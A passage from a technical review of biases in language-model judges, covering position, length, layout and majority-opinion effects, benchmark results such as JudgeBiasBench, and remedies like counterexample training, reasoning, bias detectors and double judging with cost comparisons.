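| Claims always support the wrong answer | 71.2% | 84.2% |
| Claims support each answer half the time | 89.7% | 80.0% |

When every claim in training was misleading, the model learned to go against the majority, so it did worse when the majority was right. Balanced training gave nearly all of the benefit without this drawback. It also used a different reward from Zhou and colleagues' method, with an extra penalty for following a misleading claim.

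In Zhou and colleagues' biased pairs, the majority always supports the worse answer. Mixing in ordinary pairs can partly offset similar one-sidedness in length or layout, as with OffsetBias. But they presumably contain few notes about what most people prefer, so the judge can't learn from them that the majority is sometimes right. Adding biased pairs in which the majority supports the better answer would fix this.

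*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes another remedy, training on some pairs whose answers differ only in ways that don't matter to the question. Labelling these pairs as ties teaches the model to ignore such differences.

Zhou and colleagues may already have the results they need for length and layout. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports accuracy separately for three sets: Easy, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted; Normal, where the styles match; and Hard, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Zhou and colleagues give only the overall score, which can hide large changes in the separate sets. In one experiment in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), reweighting a reward model's training data raised accuracy on the Hard set by 14.2 points and lowered it on the Easy set by 14.0, while the overall score fell by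 only 0.4.

A drop on the Easy set alone does not show overcorrection, because a biased model gets some of those pairs right only by favouring elaborate answers. An overcorrected model would score lower on the Easy set than on the Hard set. After the reweighting, the reward model still scored higher on the Easy set (73.6%) than on the Hard set (56.6%), so it still favoured elaborate answers.

Many newer tests have the same limitation as JudgeBiasBench. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests citations, confident tone and formatting by adding the feature being tested to incorrect answers and making the correct ones plain or hesitant.

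A test in both directions also needs pairs of answers that are close in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told GPT-5.5 and two other prompted judges to ignore citations. On pairs with one clearly wrong answer, including some where the correct answer had the citations, accuracy stayed at 93.0% or higher. But when both answers reached the correct result and the one without citations supported it more completely, stricter instructions turned some correct verdicts into ties.

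### Biases outside the list

The training pairs and JudgeBiasBench cover the same 12 biases, so the fall in BSR doesn't show whether the judge also resists other biases. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by leaving a few biases out of training, but they report no such experiment. The general benchmarks don't test this either, because they don't measure sensitivity to particular features outside those 12.

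The OffsetBias results suggest that training against one set of biases doesn't carry over very well to another. With the hinge loss, the OffsetBias data lowered a reward model's BSR by only 3.7 points, compared with 18.9 for pairs built from the test's list of biases.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that resistance to one bias can carry over to some others. After training only on majority claims, their model kept its choice more often when they added irrelevant personal details alongside the wrong answer, with the rate rising from 40.6% to 79.7%. For claims that experts supported the wrong answer, the rate rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. Position bias didn't improve, and accuracy when the correct answer came second fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

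Reducing one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a chatbot with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The chatbot's answers became shorter but overconfident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The researchers prove that scores on a fixed test set can't always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias. They recommend also using the corrected reward to train a model or pick the best of many answers, and then checking several features of the results. Zhou and colleagues didn't use their judges to train a chatbot.

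In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for other biases by having a language model study a judge's mistakes and suggest biases that might explain them. The language model then rewrote JudgeBench's wrong answers to trigger each suspected bias, and they counted the bias as real if the judge made more errors. They found 27 biases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Zhou and colleagues started from, and the rewritten answers raised its average error rate from 43.4% to 48.1%. Any increase in errors counted, so some of the 27 may be noise. Running the same search on the trained judge would show how many remain.

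## Fine-tuned and prompted judges on the same tests

Zhou and colleagues used JudgeBiasBench to test eleven generative judges, some fine-tuned for judging and others general-purpose models that only follow a prompt. They concluded that the fine-tuned judges are more easily swayed by irrelevant features. The best prompted models did far better than the fine-tuned judges, but they are also newer and mostly larger. Only one fine-tuned judge was tested alongside the model it started from, and it had a lower bias sensitivity rate (BSR) than that model.

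### Results by bias

The test pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs with human labels. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each of the 12 biases. Except in the length test, they used only pairs whose worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, to keep length from distorting the other results. After filtering, between 291 and 500 pairs remained for each bias.

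The first four judges in the table are fine-tuned and the rest are prompted. The last column is the drop in accuracy, in points, from clean pairs to biased ones, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy, clean pairs | Position BSR | Length BSR | Layout BSR | Overall BSR, 12 biases | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.5% | 59.1% | 35.9% | 31.6% | 10.7 |
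| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 15.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| Selene-8B | 75.2% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 23.9% | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.2% | not reported | not reported | not reported | 31.6% | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 30.0% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 26.9% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
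| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 7.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 4.9 |

The overall rates are accurate to within about two points, but the rates for individual biases are less certain. JudgeLM-7B's length figure, for example, is based on about 154 correct verdicts and could be off by 8 points.

Some of the widest gaps are on biases not shown in the table. When the worse answer gained specific details such as numbers and technical terms, Auto-J reversed 75.1% of its correct verdicts and Prometheus 68.6%, compared with 12.5% for Qwen3-8B and 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A confident tone led Prometheus to reverse 68.4% of its correct verdicts.

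Fine-tuned and prompted judges differ less clearly on layout bias. JudgeLM-7B resists it better than Qwen2.5-7B does, but Selene does worse than both Qwen models. Layout bias also sways Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than any other bias does, at about twice the model's overall rate.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that large general-purpose models resist bias because they know more, and that current fine-tuning may teach judges to rely on superficial features. The models' ages could also explain the results in the table, since JudgeLM and Auto-J date from 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. GPT-3.5, a prompted judge from the older generation, has an overall BSR of 35.2%, between JudgeLM-7B and Auto-J.

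Selene is a better comparison because its developers built it from Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall BSR is 23.9%, against 31.6% for the prompted Llama model, and it is also more accurate on clean pairs. So fine-tuning doesn't have to make a judge easier to sway. Zhou and colleagues also trained judges from Qwen2.5-7B, and even the one trained without biased pairs had a lower BSR than the untrained model.

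However, Selene and Llama-3.1-8B both lose about 14 points of accuracy on the biased pairs, even though Selene changes fewer verdicts, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

A high BSR can also come from guessing rather than bias. A judge that chose at random would have a BSR of 50%, because half of its correct verdicts would be wrong the second time. JudgeLM-7B is right on only 53.4% of clean pairs, but its BSR of 31.6% seems to come mostly from bias. A random judge would also correct half of its wrong verdicts, but JudgeLM-7B corrected only 13% of them (279 of 2,098), so the added features do make it favor the worse answer. Its low accuracy may be partly due to ties, which it can declare and which the scoring may count as wrong.

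The drop in accuracy is less sensitive to guessing, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out. JudgeLM-7B's drop is about the same as that of both Qwen models, while Auto-J and Prometheus lose about twice as much accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 verdicts go from right to wrong and 291 go from wrong to right, so many of its reversals were probably on pairs where it had only a slight preference. The drop may understate JudgeLM-7B's bias, because if bias already causes many of its mistakes on clean pairs, it has fewer correct verdicts left to lose.

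### A closer look at position bias

Answer order is the clearest exception to the claim that fine-tuned judges are easier to sway than prompted ones. The fine-tuned judges Auto-J and Selene reverse about 15% of their correct verdicts when the better answer moves from first place to second, compared with 30.0% for prompted Qwen2.5-7B and 45.8% for prompted Qwen3-8B.

As explained earlier, BSR does not detect bias toward the second answer, but accuracy on clean pairs gives a rough check for it. The position test starts with the better answer first, while the majority-opinion test uses 500 pairs from the same source without putting the better answer first. A judge that favoured the second answer should therefore be less accurate on the position test's clean pairs.

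| Judge | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, order not fixed | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 51.6% | 51.0% | 35.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 62.0% | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.2% | 64.2% | 45.8% |
| Selene-8B | 71.6% | 68.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 66.4% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 73.0% | 72.2% |

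The last column is the accuracy with the better answer first, multiplied by the share of those verdicts that survive the move.

Auto-J and Selene show no sign of favouring the second answer. None of the four fine-tuned judges gains more than 3 points when the better answer comes first, while the two Qwen models gain at least 20. The comparison is rough, because the two sets may contain different pairs and the paper doesn't report how often the better answer came first in the second set. Still, a 20-point gap is hard to explain without a strong general preference for the first answer.

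JudgeLM-7B and Prometheus have little overall preference for the first or second answer, yet they reverse about 31% of their correct verdicts when the answers are swapped. Their position effects must therefore vary from pair to pair or be partly random. JudgeLM's result is consistent with the earlier argument about swap augmentation, that training on both orders can remove an overall preference more easily than effects that depend on the question.

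A judge with a low position BSR can still be inaccurate. Auto-J's position BSR is about half of Qwen2.5-7B's, but the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is 7.5 percentage points higher for Qwen2.5-7B, because it gets many more pairs right before the answers are swapped.

### Away from familiar data

The full JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of JudgeLM's own test pairs, but it matches the human label on only 53% of the clean HelpSteer3 pairs here. The two figures use different labels. HelpSteer3 may also be harder, but difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen2.5-7B gets 71.8% without any judge training. JudgeLM learned from answers by 2023 models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and its skill seems to carry over poorly to answers by newer models.

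Selene's results vary widely between benchmarks. On RewardBench, it is right in both answer orders on 80.2% of pairs, compared with 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B without judge training. It also leads by 3.6 points on RMB and 7.2 on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code, it scores 24.9%, below Llama's 30.3%. That difference is about 19 pairs and could be noise, but an 18-point gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

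A developer who plans to use a fine-tuned judge on a new task should therefore test it on that task against its base model, rather than rely only on a published score from a familiar benchmark.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low BSRs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to reasoning. The result for Kimi K2, a large model that doesn't reason at length before answering, weakens this claim, because its overall BSR is 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini's 12.3%. Its BSR for position is much higher, though, at 25.4%, compared with 7.9% to 9.6% for the three reasoning models.

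Jayarao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. They took 1,000 examples from RewardBench, changed something irrelevant in each and measured how often the judge kept its verdict. For the length test, they used only tasks with checkable answers and had another model lengthen the worse answer.

| What changed | Verdict kept, no reasoning | Verdict kept, with reasoning |
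|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.86% | 83.48% |
| Note that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Named source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20% | 93.24% |
| Source's gender, race or health status | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Irrelevant detail about the source | 89.19% | 93.76% |

Reasoning helped most with length and order biases. The gain on order was largest for reasoning tasks, where consistency rose from 76.44% to 96.40% and accuracy rose by about as much. In ordinary chat, where accuracy was already above 95%, consistency didn't change. This fits the OffsetBias section's account that position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

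Reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 10.5 points across the four categories and took about 1.8 times as much computation as an immediate verdict, slightly less than judging every pair twice. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

The benefit of reasoning depends on the model's ability. With reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B scored 46.60% on difficult chat comparisons, up from 44.52% but still worse than guessing. Some of the changed verdicts in the table may be due to chance, because both modes sampled their output. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test layout bias, which affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet most.

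### A separate bias detector

Developers usually can't retrain a closed model as freely as an open one. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the judge unchanged and training a second model to detect bias in its verdicts. This detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the name of the judge. It reasons about whether length, position, majority opinion or emotional tone influenced the verdict, then answers yes or no. If it answers yes, the judge reads the detector's reasoning and decides again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

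To train the detector, Yang and colleagues gave judges an ordinary and a biased version of each question. They labelled a verdict biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the biased one. A larger reasoning model then explained each case, and they kept an explanation only if it reached the correct label. This left about 1,670 examples, which they used to fine-tune detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

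Adding the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight prompted judges on the biased versions by an average of 18.5 points. The gains varied greatly by bias. The table gives results for two of the judges, in percent, before and after adding the detector.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length, accuracy | 71.6 → 91.2 | 20.2 → 92.0 |
| Length, right on both versions | 70.8 → 86.6 | 15.2 → 44.0 |
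| Position, accuracy | 66.5 → 65.3 | 60.7 → 62.4 |
| Position, right in both orders | 54.4 → 61.0 | 34.6 → 43.4 |
| Majority opinion, accuracy | 51.8 → 58.8 | 34.6 → 54.0 |
| Emotional tone, accuracy | 82.4 → 85.2 | 64.4 → 86.6 |

The length test is extreme, because the correct answer to a math problem is only the final number, about 2 tokens, while the wrong answer has about 139 tokens of working. Llama-3.1-8B's score also looks too good to come from removing bias alone. With the detector, it is right on 92.0% of the biased versions but on both versions of only 44.0% of the problems, so it can be right on at most 52% of the ordinary versions, where the two answers are similar in length. Removing a bias should only bring a judge back to its ordinary accuracy, but here the score on the biased versions is at least 40 points higher than that.

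The detector may have taught the judge to prefer the short answer, or it may have solved the problem and passed on the solution. Yang and colleagues tested the first possibility with new examples in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got all of them wrong, while the one trained on reasoning still did well. That makes the second explanation more likely. The help is useful either way, but it may not extend to questions the detector can't solve.

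On position, the detector made the two judges more consistent without making them much more accurate, as the consistency reward did for J1.

Yang and colleagues report that judges with the detector beat fine-tuned judges by 17.2 points. However, they trained the detector on the same four biases that the test covers, so a judge trained on the same data might have done as well. In effect, they trained a separate model on data built to counter bias and used it alongside the judge. One small detector can serve many judges, including closed ones, but every verdict requires at least one extra call.

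### Prompted judges in 2026

Studies of newer models disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. In 2026, Soumik gave five prompted judges pairs of identical answers, found that none preferred either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and called position bias negligible. But a judge can easily see that identical answers are equal and declare a tie, so this test is weak evidence of how it treats different answers of similar quality. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge MT-bench pairs in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed, 32.8% of the pairs ended in a tie.

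*BayesJudge* tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of real summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the 908 order-dependent verdicts described earlier, GPT-4o-mini gave 329, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142. GPT-4o-mini favored the answer shown second, choosing it in both orders on 273 pairs and the answer shown first in both orders on 27. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, those counts were 68 and 38.

The prompt may have made these effects worse because it required a single-letter answer, so the judges couldn't write out any reasoning before the verdict. The summaries in each pair also describe the same article, and many pairs were probably close in quality.

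Claude Haiku 4.5 stands out in another large study too. Cai and colleagues collected about 410,000 judgments from 21 prompted judges, showing each pair of answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-bench and PandaLM in both orders. The position effects varied considerably in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. On Chatbot Arena, the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the order was swapped were Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM4-9B, Mistral-Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The last of these is a very small reasoning model, and its result again suggests that reasoning doesn't help much below a certain level of ability.

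A recent release date doesn't guarantee a fair judge. The commercial models in these two studies are all small and inexpensive, and the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. But developers often choose cheap models for judging because they need so many verdicts, and two such models can differ greatly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do. Running a few hundred pairs in both orders would reveal a problem as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's.

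Layout bias has been harder to reduce. Soumik's judges compared the same content in plain prose and with headings, lists and other formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. These preferences are far stronger than leading models' layout BSRs on JudgeBiasBench, probably because the two answers in each of Soumik's pairs are equal in quality.

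### Better prompts as a remedy

Soumik also compared ways of reducing bias without training. The most useful were step-by-step reasoning, which takes one call, and a combined method that takes two. In the combined method, the judge reasons and scores five criteria, then does the same with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. The table gives the percentage agreement with human labels on 400 MT-bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

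| Judge | MT-bench: basic prompt | MT-bench: reasoning | MT-bench: combined | LLMBar: basic prompt | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
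| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Reasoning never lowered agreement in these tests, though most of the gains could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 13 points on LLMBar. The combined method gave the best results on MT-bench for three judges, and its gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, where a tie is never correct, the combined method lowered agreement for three judges.

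The combined method works better than simply judging twice, partly because it produces fewer contradictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced ties on MT-bench from 32.8% to 12.5%.

Prompting reduced the other biases much less. Reasoning lowered the preference for formatted text from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, which leaves most of the bias in place. No method reduced length bias in every judge. These results are the strongest argument for training on counterexamples.

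### Training once or judging twice

Judging each pair twice means paying for an extra call every time, while training is mostly a one-time cost. If training costs T and an extra call costs c, training becomes cheaper after T/c pairs.

JudgeLM's training labels cost $0.04 each. Soumik estimates that his combined method costs about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. The second call accounts for half of each cost. The table shows how many pairs a developer would have to judge to recover the cost of the labels.

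| Training labels | Compared with a second Gemini 2.5 Flash call | Compared with a second Claude Sonnet 4 call |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 ($140) | 280,000 pairs | about 19,000 pairs |
| 100,000 ($4,000) | 8 million pairs | about 530,000 pairs |

These figures leave out the computing cost of training and assume that the fine-tuned judge costs as much to run as the first call. Judging twice is clearly cheaper for an occasional ranking of a few models. But a judge that supplies rewards for training a chatbot may have to give hundreds of thousands of verdicts, and at that volume avoiding the second call can save more than the labels cost.

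The calculation also assumes that training makes the second call unnecessary, but even JudgeLM-33B and J1-8B still change some verdicts with the order.

A developer can train a small judge and still run it twice on each pair, because each run is cheap. JudgeLM-7B takes 3 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs when it doesn't give reasons. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost 80 cents, or $0.00016 per pair. Judging every pair twice would cost $0.00032, still less than the $0.0005 for one of Soumik's Gemini 2.5 Flash calls. If JudgeLM writes out its reasons, however, a single verdict costs about $0.0027, which is more than the Gemini call.

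Cai and colleagues propose a way to rank models with fewer calls than judging every pair twice. Their method estimates each judge's position bias from the data and subtracts it. In one test, they used the five most order-sensitive judges and kept the reversed version of only 5% of the comparisons, or about 1.05 calls per pair. Their rankings stayed stable on all three benchmarks, while rankings computed without accounting for answer order became much less accurate.

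Their method assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair, which the JudgeLM results make doubtful. In a simulation where the bias varied strongly between pairs, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93, so the method tolerates a fair amount of variation. But it corrects a ranking built from many verdicts and can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it is of little use when each verdict serves as a training reward.
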